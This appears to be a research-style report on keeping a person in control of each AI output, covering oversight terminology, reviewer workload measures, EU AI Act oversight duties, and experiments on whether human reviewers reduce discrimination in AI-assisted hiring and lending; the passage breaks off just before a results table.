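# Step-by-step human control of AI: effects on fairness and on the people who do the checking

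## What it means to keep a person in control of every step

Under step-by-step control, no output of an AI system takes effect until a person has accepted, edited or rejected it. Translators work this way when they correct machine drafts, as do writers who use a grammar checker and bank staff who must approve a recommendation before a loan goes through. Companies and lawmakers often count on such arrangements to catch unfair or harmful results. Someone then has to read and decide on each suggestion for as long as the system produces them. How much protection this gives, and how much of a burden it puts on the person checking, depend on details that the usual phrase, "human in the loop", leaves out.

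The Turkish sentence *O bir doktor* can mean "He is a doctor" or "She is a doctor", because Turkish has one pronoun, *o*, for "he", "she" and "it". A translation tool has to pick one, and it may show the translator "He is a doctor" next to the original. The translator can confirm the line, type over it, or delete it and start again. If the doctor is a woman, the translator changes "He" to "She" before confirming. The sentence enters the client's document only after the translator confirms it.

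A grammar checker starts from text that a person has already written. If someone types "Neither of the reports were ready", the program underlines "were" and suggests "was". The writer can accept the correction with one click, dismiss it with another, or rewrite the whole sentence. If the writer ignores the underlining, the original wording stays, whereas a translator who never confirms the line leaves the client without a sentence.

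In exception review, the AI proceeds by default and a person steps in only when a warning appears or something looks wrong. Phone autocorrect works this way. It swaps a word when the user presses the space bar, before the user has approved the change, and a user who notices a bad swap can undo it. Under full automation, nobody is ready to step in, as when a shopping site translates its customers' comments and publishes them unread. In this report, the reviewer is the person who does the checking, whether a professional overseer or just the user of the tool.

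### Gates and switches

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish the first two arrangements by cause and effect. A person is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce an effective output without them. A person is "on the loop" if the process produces its output anyway but they could have prevented or changed it. Baum and Laux compare the first position to a gate and the second to a switch. The way to tell them apart is to imagine the person absent. A document stays unfinished if its translator goes home, whereas autocorrect keeps working when the phone's owner looks away.

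This test shows how to classify a reviewer who reads everything and changes nothing. If an output needs the reviewer's sign-off, the sign-off is a gate, however routine it has become. If not, watching without intervening makes no causal difference to that output, although Baum and Laux still see value in it because the watcher would have stopped a bad one. The test applies to one process at a time. In their example, a self-driving car waits for the driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is a gate for the lane changes, a switch for the route, and a passenger during the emergency braking.

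A gate can still be a poor safeguard. Someone who must approve every decision, but clicks "approve" without judging any of them, fits the causal definition and provides no oversight. Baum and Laux think an attentive person at a switch may protect people better. Scrutiny can also weaken simply because harmless requests keep coming (approval fatigue). Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for the corrective role, because a person whom the process needs in order to run is part of that process and lacks some of the distance that oversight requires. Where the same person has to fill both roles, they recommend a second, independent overseer who looks at the pattern of decisions.

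The reviewer's powers at the gate also matter. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, sort arrangements by how far a person's answer can alter the result. A route planner may offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or involve the driver throughout, from the choice of destination to the number of stops. They call the accept-or-reject version "trivial monitoring" and place it "on the loop", because the driver can halt the machine but cannot influence what it computes. Baum and Laux would call the same driver a gate, provided the planner waits for an answer. Both descriptions are correct, because Baum and Laux look at whether the output requires the person's answer, while Chiodo and colleagues look at how much the person can shape it. Step-by-step control with a right to edit gives the reviewer more influence than a bare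 veto, but the reviewer then has to find a better answer as well as notice a bad one.

The vocabulary is unsettled, which can cause misunderstandings. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) use "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the AI makes the decision and people supply corrections or advice, such as a video recommender that learns from users' feedback. They use "AI-in-the-loop" when the person is in charge. Their example is a physician who prescribes oral steroids to a diabetic patient with a knee injury. The software suggests reconsidering, and the physician decides whether the pain justifies the risk. Baum and Laux would describe that physician as "in the loop" and would probably describe the viewer who gives feedback as "on the loop".

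For Natarajan and colleagues, this choice of words affects how a system should be evaluated. The AI's accuracy is a reasonable measure of the whole system when the AI makes the decisions. But an accurate model may still lead to bad decisions when a person makes them, because the person can misread its output or trust it only when it agrees with what they already believed. On that view, testing whether step-by-step control makes a system fairer requires measuring the reviewer's final decisions.

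### One scale or two dimensions

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a list that places such arrangements on a single scale of ten levels of automation. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reprints and criticises the list. The right-hand column of the table below matches the levels to the arrangements described above.

| Level | What the computer does | Arrangement |
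|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The person works alone |
| 2 | Lays out all the options | Step-by-step control |
| 3 | Cuts the options down to a few | Step-by-step control |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Step-by-step control |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the person approves | Step-by-step control |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | Exception review |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Exception review, after the event |
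| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks | Exception review, after the event |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it computes that it should | Close to full automation |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person | Full automation |

Baum and Laux point out that the list treats the move from level 5 to level 6 as one more increment, although this is where the reviewer goes from having to approve each action to only being able to stop it. If the reviewer is away from the desk, everything waits at level 5 but goes through at level 6.

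Shneiderman objects to the single scale because it implies that more automation always means less human control. He calls this trade-off unnecessary. The US Society of Automotive Engineers carried it over into its six levels for self-driving cars. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected. That same year, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the scale by separating four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The level of automation can then differ between stages, so a translation tool can do nearly all of the analysis and still leave the last stage to the translator.

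Shneiderman proposes separate axes for automation and human control. Riding a bicycle or playing the piano combines high control with low automation. An airbag combines low control with high automation, because nobody has time to approve its release. For complex and poorly understood tasks, he wants both to be high, as with surgical robots that let a surgeon make finer incisions. He cites spell checking as an everyday example of automation that preserves the user's control, and he credits the computer scientist Jeffrey Heer with showing how to do the same for translation. He also warns against too much human control, and he approves of breath-test locks that stop drunk drivers from starting their cars.

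His examples show that the trade-off on the single scale is avoidable. A translation tool can draft a whole book while the translator keeps the last word on every sentence. The examples do not show that such control takes little time, because neither axis measures the reviewer's time. If a tool produces 10,000 sentences a day and each takes ten seconds to check, checking them all takes nearly 28 hours, more than three people's working days. Good design can shorten the ten seconds, and it can also change what the person does at each step. Chiodo and colleagues note that a person can answer twenty yes-or-no questions but could not choose from one menu of all their combinations, which would have more than a million entries. Even so, if the output grows and the number of reviewers does not, reviewers must give each suggestion less attention or skip some.

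In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data, considers real-time review of every decision often impractical in high-volume work such as welfare distribution. It describes checking a sample instead, but warns that people whose cases fall outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody notices. This leaves a trade-off between checking every decision and checking well with the people available.

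### Measuring the load on the reviewer

Researchers call the burden that such work places on a person "workload". Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)*, describes it as the burden on a human operator of accomplishing what a mission requires, and lists fatigue, stress, illness and accidents among the possible effects. For a reviewer, workload is the mental and time demand of a task relative to what that person can give. Reviewing two hundred suggestions in a morning may be easy for an experienced translator but impossible for a beginner. *Lunar base agent-based modeling* quotes a similar point from Hart and Lowell Staveland (1988), that workload arises from the task, the circumstances and the operator's skills and perceptions together.

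Specialists have never agreed on a definition of mental workload. *Human Mental Workload* (Longo, Wickens and colleagues, 2022) surveyed more than 500 publications, and *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) counts 68 different definitions in that survey. One of the simplest is Wickens's ratio of the time a task requires to the time available. This ratio works well for calculating whether a checker has enough time, but it leaves out the strain of concentrating. Hart notes that watching for rare events can produce very high workload even though it seems undemanding, because boredom makes it hard to keep going.

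The most common instrument is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index or NASA-TLX, which came out of aviation research in the 1980s. By the count in *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly 10% of the papers at the 2024 edition of CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, used it. The person rates six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. *Processing and analysis of portable EEG data for cognitive load assessment* sets out the scoring. Each rating *r* runs from 0 to 100. The person also goes through the 15 possible pairs of dimensions and picks the more relevant one each time, and the number of times a dimension wins is its weight *w*. The overall score is

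(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15.

Suppose a translator who has checked drafts for an hour rates mental demand at 70 (weight 5), time pressure at 60 (weight 4), effort at 65 (weight 3), performance at 30 (weight 2), frustration at 50 (weight 1) and physical demand at 10 (weight 0). A high mark for performance means a poor result. The weighted score is 895/15, or about 60. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons that set the weights and take the plain average, here 47.5. Hart found 29 studies that compared the two versions, with mixed results, and concluded that researchers could use either one.

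The questionnaire scores time pressure and frustration separately, which is useful because they call for different remedies. Its weakness is that nobody knows what score is too high. Hart called this threshold the "redline" and thought a generally useful one was a long way off, since people's ratings shift with whatever they did just before. Babaei and colleagues tested the NASA-TLX against a newer questionnaire on a representative computer task and found little evidence that the two agreed, or that either was sensitive to the differences that matter to designers. Matthews et al. (2019) suggest that such ratings may reflect how people see themselves more than how their brains are handling the task. When the same people rate two ways of checking, a large gap between the scores is still informative, but a small gap means little, and a single score does not show that a job is bearable.

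Time on task is easier to collect, because most software can log it without asking anyone anything, but it does not show why a task took as long as it did. *Developing an Integrated Evaluation Model for Physician Comprehensive Workload* makes a similar point about doctors' hours and patient counts, which are simple to track but may not show what causes the workload. The ambiguity is worse for reviewers, because two seconds on a suggestion may mean that it was plainly right or that the reviewer did not read it.

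Measures such as pupil size and heart rate can track a person's state from moment to moment, while a questionnaire usually gives one score at the end. But these measures also react to things other than the task. Longo and colleagues report clear differences between people's bodily responses to real work and to simulations of it, so heart rate measured in a laboratory may be a poor guide to real work. They recommend combining self-report, task performance and physiological measures, but find that researchers rarely do.

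### What EU law asks of the overseer

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. The people overseeing them must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

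Most of these are powers to correct, and a system under exception review can provide them. The Article requires step-by-step control only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Even this rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

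*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a continuing difficulty with the duty concerning automation bias, which is to define when an overseer has recognised the bias, or when oversight is effective at all. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, object that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A warning in a manual might make a reviewer aware of the bias without changing the screen and the daily quota that encourage it.

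None of this applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028.

Article 14 contains no requirement about the overseer's workload, such as a minimum time per decision or a maximum number of cases, and it does not mention fatigue. The nearest provision is in the European Commission's *Article 26*, which requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and give them "the necessary support". A regulator could interpret "support", or the demand that oversight be effective, as requiring that overseers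 have enough time, but Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

The EDPS is more specific, although it does not offer its paper as legal interpretation. It tells organisations to give reviewers sufficient time, arrange their duties to prevent cognitive overload, and have outside auditors check for both. One of its cases is the system that Poland's public employment services used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups, which received different levels of help. Client advisers were authorised to override the sorting, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

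## Which unfair outcomes a check at each step can stop

The argument for giving people like the Polish advisers an override is that they may have information about a client that the software lacks, and can stop a bad output before it affects anyone. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, find three links between oversight and fairness in the literature. A reviewer may correct a biased output. The law can hold a reviewer responsible, but not software. And a person can respond to circumstances that a fixed rule does not cover.

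One example is a student who keeps getting low marks. An automated assessment registers only the marks, but a teacher who talks to the student may learn of a learning disability, an undiagnosed mental health problem, or siblings to look after at home, and can extend a deadline or set a different kind of test. In border control, police officers review an AI system's analysis of passenger records before deciding whether to investigate a traveller further, so an officer who spots a mistake can spare the traveller the investigation.

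How much a reviewer can add depends on what information they receive. The teacher learns about the disability from the student, because the marks don't show it. A loan officer who sees only the fields that the software has already processed can weigh the same facts differently but cannot add new ones.

### What the reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions a person must meet to reduce the risks of an AI system: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

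Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects. A reviewer using a tool that assesses university applications may have enough of it if they can disregard a recommendation and report the fault to the tool's provider. A broken stop button gives no causal power, and neither does an office that ignores reviewers' objections by default.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. The translator with the Turkish sentence about a doctor needs to know that the doctor is a woman, or at least that the original doesn't specify the doctor's gender. Some risks also require knowledge of a culture or its social norms.

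A person has self-control if they can decide on an action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues describe someone who watches over a fleet of self-driving cars and finds the job so dull that their mind wanders. Severe lack of sleep has a similar effect.

A reviewer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions could instead use the override to push down applicants of colour whom the system had ranked highly. A reviewer's ordinary job duties can also conflict with reducing the risk. Sterz and colleagues imagine a personnel manager who must prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates to interview. If the manager can correct an unfair shortlist only by adding people who look weaker on paper, they cannot fully do both.

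On this account, anyone who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, and effective oversight also requires fitting intentions. So a reviewer who lacked the facts or the power to prevent a harm is not morally responsible for it, even if they signed off on the decision. This weakens the link with accountability that Corrêa and colleagues describe. An injured person can complain about a named reviewer, but that reviewer may not be responsible for the harm.

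Sterz and colleagues treat the conditions as matters of degree and don't say how much of each is enough. They also point out that having to justify an override may make reviewers more attentive, or may lead them to let doubtful outputs through to avoid writing the report. The EDPS calls oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Applying that test means counting what reviewers catch and what they get wrong.

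### Catches, misses and false alarms

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, suggest doing this with signal detection theory, a framework psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence. For each output, the reviewer decides whether the signs of an error are strong enough to intervene. Stopping a wrong output is a hit, letting one through is a miss, and rejecting a correct output is a false alarm. The fourth possibility is letting a correct output pass.

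The theory separates how well people can tell wrong outputs from correct ones (their sensitivity) from how readily they intervene (their response bias). Suppose two people each review 1,000 suggestions, of which 50 are wrong. Anna stops 40 of the wrong ones and also rejects 95 of the 950 correct ones. Her catch rate is 80% and her false alarm rate is 10%. Ben stops 45 wrong suggestions but rejects 190 correct ones, so his rates are 90% and 20%. The usual measure of sensitivity is

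d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Both reviewers score 2.12. Ben catches more errors only because he intervenes on weaker evidence. If Anna's manager tells her to be stricter, and she lowers her threshold to match Ben's, she will stop five more errors and reject 95 more correct suggestions. Even before that, more than two-thirds of her interventions are false alarms, because correct suggestions are so much more common than wrong ones. She may also make new mistakes when she replaces what she has rejected.

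To catch more errors without raising more false alarms, the reviewer needs better evidence or more skill in reading it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, name three requirements: the relevant information must be available, and the person must notice it and interpret it correctly. A client's note that the doctor is called Ayşe is useless if the translator never receives it. If the note is in the file, the translator still has to see it and know that Ayşe is a woman's name.

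### Why unfairness is harder to spot than a factual mistake

A reviewer can tell whether "he" is wrong by checking the doctor's gender. Facts about a job applicant rarely settle whether a rejection was unfair, because the applicant might have lost to someone better. A single attentive reviewer can stop outputs that are plainly unfair, such as a reference letter that insults an ethnic group. More often, recognizing unfairness requires comparing the person with others whose files are not on the screen.

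Corrêa and colleagues distinguish two technical definitions of fairness. Under individual fairness, people with the same attributes should receive similar predictions. To check this, the reviewer needs at least one other comparable case. Under group fairness, groups such as men and women should receive similar outcomes in proportion to their numbers, which takes many cases to check.

The reviewer also has to know which definition of fairness to apply. Langer and colleagues note that detecting unfairness requires choosing a standard, and *Automation bias in the AI Act* uses their hiring example to show how people can disagree about which one. In the example, the provider of a screening tool promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool selects three women and four men for interview. The women's selection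 rate (30%) is only 75% of the men's (40%), so the selection fails the provider's standard, but the employer may still look at the candidates and judge the process fair. US employment law has a similar four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 80% as a presumption of adverse impact, according to *Using machine bias to measure human bias* (2024).

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the provider's figure would not bind the employer's overseer. Under Article 14, the overseer is meant to protect fundamental rights, which means following EU non-discrimination law. That law has so far relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition. The AI Act does not resolve the matter. Corrêa and colleagues counted five mentions of fairness in its 144 pages and found no definition in the binding part.

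The numbers in the example are also too small for the rule. The most even way to divide seven interviews between two groups of ten is three and four, so one group's selection rate will always be below 80% of the other's. If the tool had selected 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, the ratio would be the same, but chance would be a very unlikely explanation. If a reviewer sees three women and four men and adds a fourth woman, this corrects an unfair result by the provider's standard but is a false alarm by the employer's. Until the two agree on a standard, nobody can calculate what share of unfair results the reviewer catches.

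Proving that a reviewer was biased towards the machine is no easier. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision is rarely enough to show automation bias, since demonstrating a psychological bias usually takes many observations.

### A pattern that no single reviewer can see

Suppose a translation tool has to choose a gender for job titles that the original leaves open, and it chooses the masculine 80% of the time. A reviewer checks a text with ten such titles and finds eight masculine ones. An even-handed tool, which chose either gender with equal probability, would produce eight or more masculine titles out of ten with a probability of

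(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 56 / 1,024, or about 5.5%.

The reviewer has only slight reason to be suspicious. If twenty people each checked ten titles from an even-handed tool, about one of them would see a result at least this lopsided. Now suppose ten reviewers of the biased tool combine their records and find 80 masculine titles out of 100. An even-handed tool would produce 80 or more in a set of 100 less than once in a billion tries. Yet all ten reviewers may have worked carefully, and each masculine title may have been a reasonable choice in its context.

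The table uses a signal detection model of the reviewer's suspicion, in which the reviewer reports the tool once the number of masculine titles reaches a threshold.

| Titles seen | Report the tool at | Chance of catching the 80% tool | Chance of wrongly reporting an even-handed tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 or more masculine | 88% | 17% |
| 10 | 8 or more masculine | 68% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 9 or more masculine | 38% | 1.1% |
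| 100 | 65 or more masculine | over 99.9% | 0.2% |

With ten titles, changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, but a hundred titles nearly eliminate both. This calculation assumes that the tool makes each choice independently. If one document repeats the word "engineer" thirty times and the tool treats every instance the same way, those thirty titles are closer to a single observation.

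It also assumes that an equal split is the right standard, which is disputable. If 60% of the surgeons in a country are men and the text gives no further clue, a tool that always writes "he" will be right 60% of the time, and one that picks at random half the time. But the more accurate tool will call every woman surgeon "he" unless a reviewer intervenes, and a reviewer who checks for accuracy one sentence at a time has little reason to do so.

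An unfair output differs from systemic unfairness, in which one system disadvantages a group by repeating the same tendency across many cases. Gaube and colleagues assign the two problems to different kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight changes or stops single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. Systemic oversight uses data pooled over days or weeks, for instance to monitor fairness between groups, and can lead to retraining or redesigning the system. The radiologist may also contribute to systemic oversight by reporting a recurring error to the people who maintain the software. A translator who changes "he" to "she" without reporting the error corrects the client's document but leaves the tool unchanged for the next customer.

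### Whether many reviewers can break up a shared error

Reviewers could correct the pattern without seeing it if they changed enough individual titles. In the example, they would have to change 30 of the 80 masculine titles, or three in eight, and leave all the feminine ones alone to reach an equal split. If they changed only one in ten of the masculine titles, 72 would still be masculine.

It also matters whether the same people are turned down every time they apply for jobs or loans. Hiring managers at different firms have different prejudices and preferences, so an applicant rejected by one may be accepted by another. If all the firms use the same screening tool, it can wrongly reject the same applicant at every firm. According to Hedden and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Creel and Hellman warned about such "algorithmic leviathans" in 2022 and proposed making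 it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) reports that Hirevue, a vendor of hiring software, had 700 client companies in 2021, including over 30% of the Fortune 100.

Bommasani and colleagues measure the overlap by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if failures were independent. Suppose three employers each reject 20% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, all three will reject 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If they use the same tool with the same criteria, they will all reject the same 20%, and the measure is 20 / 0.8 = 25. Each employer's rejection rate is 20% in both cases, so an employer can't tell them apart from its own figures alone.

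Human reviewers could reduce this overlap. Suppose one tool wrongly rejects a qualified applicant at five firms. If the reviewer at each firm independently has a 30% chance of noticing and reversing the mistake, the chance that all five firms turn her away is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If each reviewer has only a 2% chance, it is about 90%. Reviewers therefore have to reverse mistakes fairly often for their independence to help an applicant much.

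Reviewers' mistakes also have to differ. If every reviewer relies on the same clue in the file, they will all correct the same 30% of wrongful rejections, and the other 70% of those applicants will be rejected by every firm they try. A tool that shows every reviewer the same suggestion can make their mistakes more alike through anchoring, the pull of a first suggestion on later judgement. For example, Sterz and colleagues describe how a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant becomes more aware of information that fits the score. People can even acquire an AI system's bias, an effect that *Warning people about the risk of AI error* set out to reduce. Asking reviewers to form a view before they see the output may keep their judgements more independent.

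Reviewers who share a prejudice can create a gap between groups that the tool's own decisions did not have. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects men and women equally often, but reviewers reverse 30% of the mistakes about men and only 10% of those about women. After five applications, 17% of the wrongly rejected men have been rejected every time, compared with 59% of the women.

Research can measure how alike human prejudices are. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Kline and others in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. Because the bias was unevenly spread, an applicant who met it at one firm had some chance of avoiding it at another. But the remaining firms accounted for over half of the bias, so applying elsewhere was far from complete protection.

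The evidence that shared software causes shared failures is fairly good but incomplete. Bommasani and colleagues trained sets of models on US census data and German credit records, giving the models in each set either the same sample or different samples from the same source. Models trained on the same sample generally failed the same individuals more often, even though the error rates were nearly identical. Building models on one large pre-trained model gave mixed results. For images, failures overlapped more among models trained from scratch than among those with a shared base, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Overlap was also consistently greater for individuals than for racial groups, so comparing group averages can miss people whom every system fails.

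*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) extended the work to systems in use and found the same excess of people whom every system failed. Most improvements to individual models did not significantly reduce this excess, so a vendor's more accurate tool may do little for the people whom all the tools get wrong.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that sharing one algorithm leaves more people without jobs. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. When firms share one and the first firm hires the top candidate, the runner-up moves to the top of the next firm's list. A shared algorithm may exclude different people than separate algorithms would. It will exclude a whole group if it ranks all the group's members last, but separate algorithms can also leave a group without jobs,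 even when none of them ranks the group last.

This reply is strong for hiring, as long as the number of jobs is fixed, but weaker where people are not competing for limited places. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, a candidate would have a better chance with several algorithms than with one. Lending is closer to that situation when a lender approves every applicant above a certain score. So is translation, because there is no limit on how many doctors a tool can call "he".

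*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that firms can make worse hiring choices collectively when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method any of them would use alone. Independent judgements bring in information that the shared algorithm lacks. A reviewer who is less accurate than the algorithm may therefore still improve the overall result, provided the reviewer does not simply repeat its answer.

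According to Hedden and Raghavan, one advantage of a single algorithm is that discrimination may be easier to detect when outcomes depend directly on one ranking. Reviewers make that connection less direct. If only some reviewers correct the tool's masculine titles, the finished translations may look fairly balanced while the tool remains biased towards men. Finding the cause of any remaining imbalance requires a record of both the tool's suggestions and the reviewers' decisions.

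## Experiments on whether reviewers reduce discrimination

Researchers have compared tools' suggestions with reviewers' decisions in hiring, lending and child protection, with conflicting results. Some reviewers copied a biased tool almost exactly, some mostly ignored the tool's advice, and some brought its results closer to equality. Reviewers can undermine the check by following the tool too readily, following it only when it suits them, or rejecting advice they should have taken.

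### Too much agreement, too little, or the wrong kind

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error caused by automation bias, the tendency to trust software too far. A recruiter makes an error of omission by overlooking a good candidate because the tool left her off its list, and an error of commission by inviting a weak candidate because the tool put him at the top, despite contrary evidence in his file. In the research the paper reviews, complex tasks and time pressure can make automation bias worse, while having to answer to other people for a decision reduces it.

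Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. People who have seen a tool make mistakes may stop using it, even when they know it is more accurate than they are. Giving them some control over its output makes them more willing to use it.

People can also agree selectively, giving more weight to advice that confirms what they already think and disputing advice that contradicts it. A manager who prefers men may catch most of a tool's mistakes against men and few of those against women, which leaves women worse off than men even if the tool treats both groups alike. The manager's overall catch rate would not show this difference.

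Something similar may have happened in American courts. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise a 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky by Alex Albright, who found that the racial gap in detention grew after judges began receiving risk scores. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the scores more closely.

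### Hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, tested 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in the summer of 2023 (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The team first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four small numbers and decided how much they would repay if a lender gave them 100 points that grew to 300.

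The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. They knew each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and score on a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence, which the researchers called an interview. The professionals earned more when the applicants they chose had solved more sums or repaid more points.

Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" model and 477 had advice from a "generic" one. The team trained both models on the 528 applicants. The generic model used all six characteristics, giving great weight to being a man and a little to being German. The fair model left out gender and nationality. Leaving these out does not guarantee equal results, because the model still used income, which can differ between men and women.

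The screen showed each applicant's overall grade and a grade for each characteristic. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants made little use of either model. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps above the other's, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They followed both models equally and, despite the warning, rated both equally fair.

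| Arm | Choices between men and women | Choices between Germans and Italians |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | German participants favoured Germans; Italian participants had no clear preference |
| Fair model | No clear preference | German participants still favoured Germans |
| Generic model | Moved towards men | Favoured Germans more strongly, with the larger change among Italian participants |

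Participants in the arm without AI showed modest preferences. The published regression implies that they chose a woman over an otherwise identical man about 54% of the time. German participants chose an Italian over an otherwise identical German about 44% of the time, and Italian participants did so 51% of the time. These choices did not always match what people had said beforehand, when 51% stated a preference for men.

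The generic model moved choices towards men in both of the team's accounts, but the accounts differ on how far. In the conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul and colleagues write that the preference for women turned into discrimination against them. The results chapter of the longer report describes only a weaker preference for women overall, with a reversal among male participants.

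In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, participants who said they preferred women or Italians chose them more often, but this link was about as strong with the fair model as with the generic model or no model. The data therefore only partly support the paper's conclusion that participants overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic model more often when its recommendations matched those preferences. Participants acted on their preferences with or without a model, which is weaker evidence than a finding that they used the model selectively.

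The same result is relevant to T. A. Khan's 2023 concern that accurate, unbiased advice could make prejudice more effective. Suppose a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, and the employer hires the woman only if she is better by at least 2. An accurate tool shows the true difference of 1, so the employer hires the man. Without the tool, the employer might happen to estimate 8 and 5 and hire the woman. The experiment found no such effect, but people followed the advice only 55% of the time, so it had little chance to produce one.

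### Diluting a bias without correcting it

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which announced the results, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. Judging how much discrimination the participants prevented also requires knowing what the generic model would have done alone. Given the weight it put on being a man, it would probably have favoured men much more than the participants did.

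A simplified case shows why. Imagine a tool that always prefers the man when a man and a woman are otherwise equal. If reviewers follow it in 55% of these pairs, they choose the woman in the other 45%. The distance from an even split falls from 50 percentage points to 5, so by this measure nine-tenths of the bias has gone, even though the reviewers may not have recognised any of it. They would get the same result by following the tool in one pair out of ten and tossing a coin for the other nine.

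Reviewers who behave like this also lose nine-tenths of the benefit of good advice. In the experiment, HR participants with either model chose applicants who had solved about 60 sums on average, slightly below the average for all applicants. Always following the advice would have raised this to 65 with the generic model and 61 with the fair one. Bankers chose applicants who repaid between 107 and 110 points, while those recommended by the generic model would have repaid 120 and those recommended by the fair model 115. These figures may overstate how well the models would do on new applicants, because the models were trained on data from the same applicants used in the experiment.

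A reviewer who corrects a tool follows its advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong, for example by following fair advice 90% of the time and discriminatory advice 20% of the time. The participants followed both models equally, so the experiment provides no evidence that they corrected the generic one. They also had a financial reason not to correct it, because its choices would have earned them the most.

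Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest another reason. They generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override a tool.

### Copying biased advice on job applications

In an American experiment, people followed biased advice much more closely. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) had 528 usable participants, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They screened applications for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each job, they had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview.

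Four of the five candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. All were men, and their names and club memberships indicated their race. Each participant screened candidates once without AI and three times with simulated AI advice, which was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers set the moderate bias by measuring how three real language models ranked such CVs, and they also tested the same bias in the opposite direction.

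The participants chose three of four qualified people, so one group was always in the majority. The table shows how often that group was white candidates for high-status jobs.

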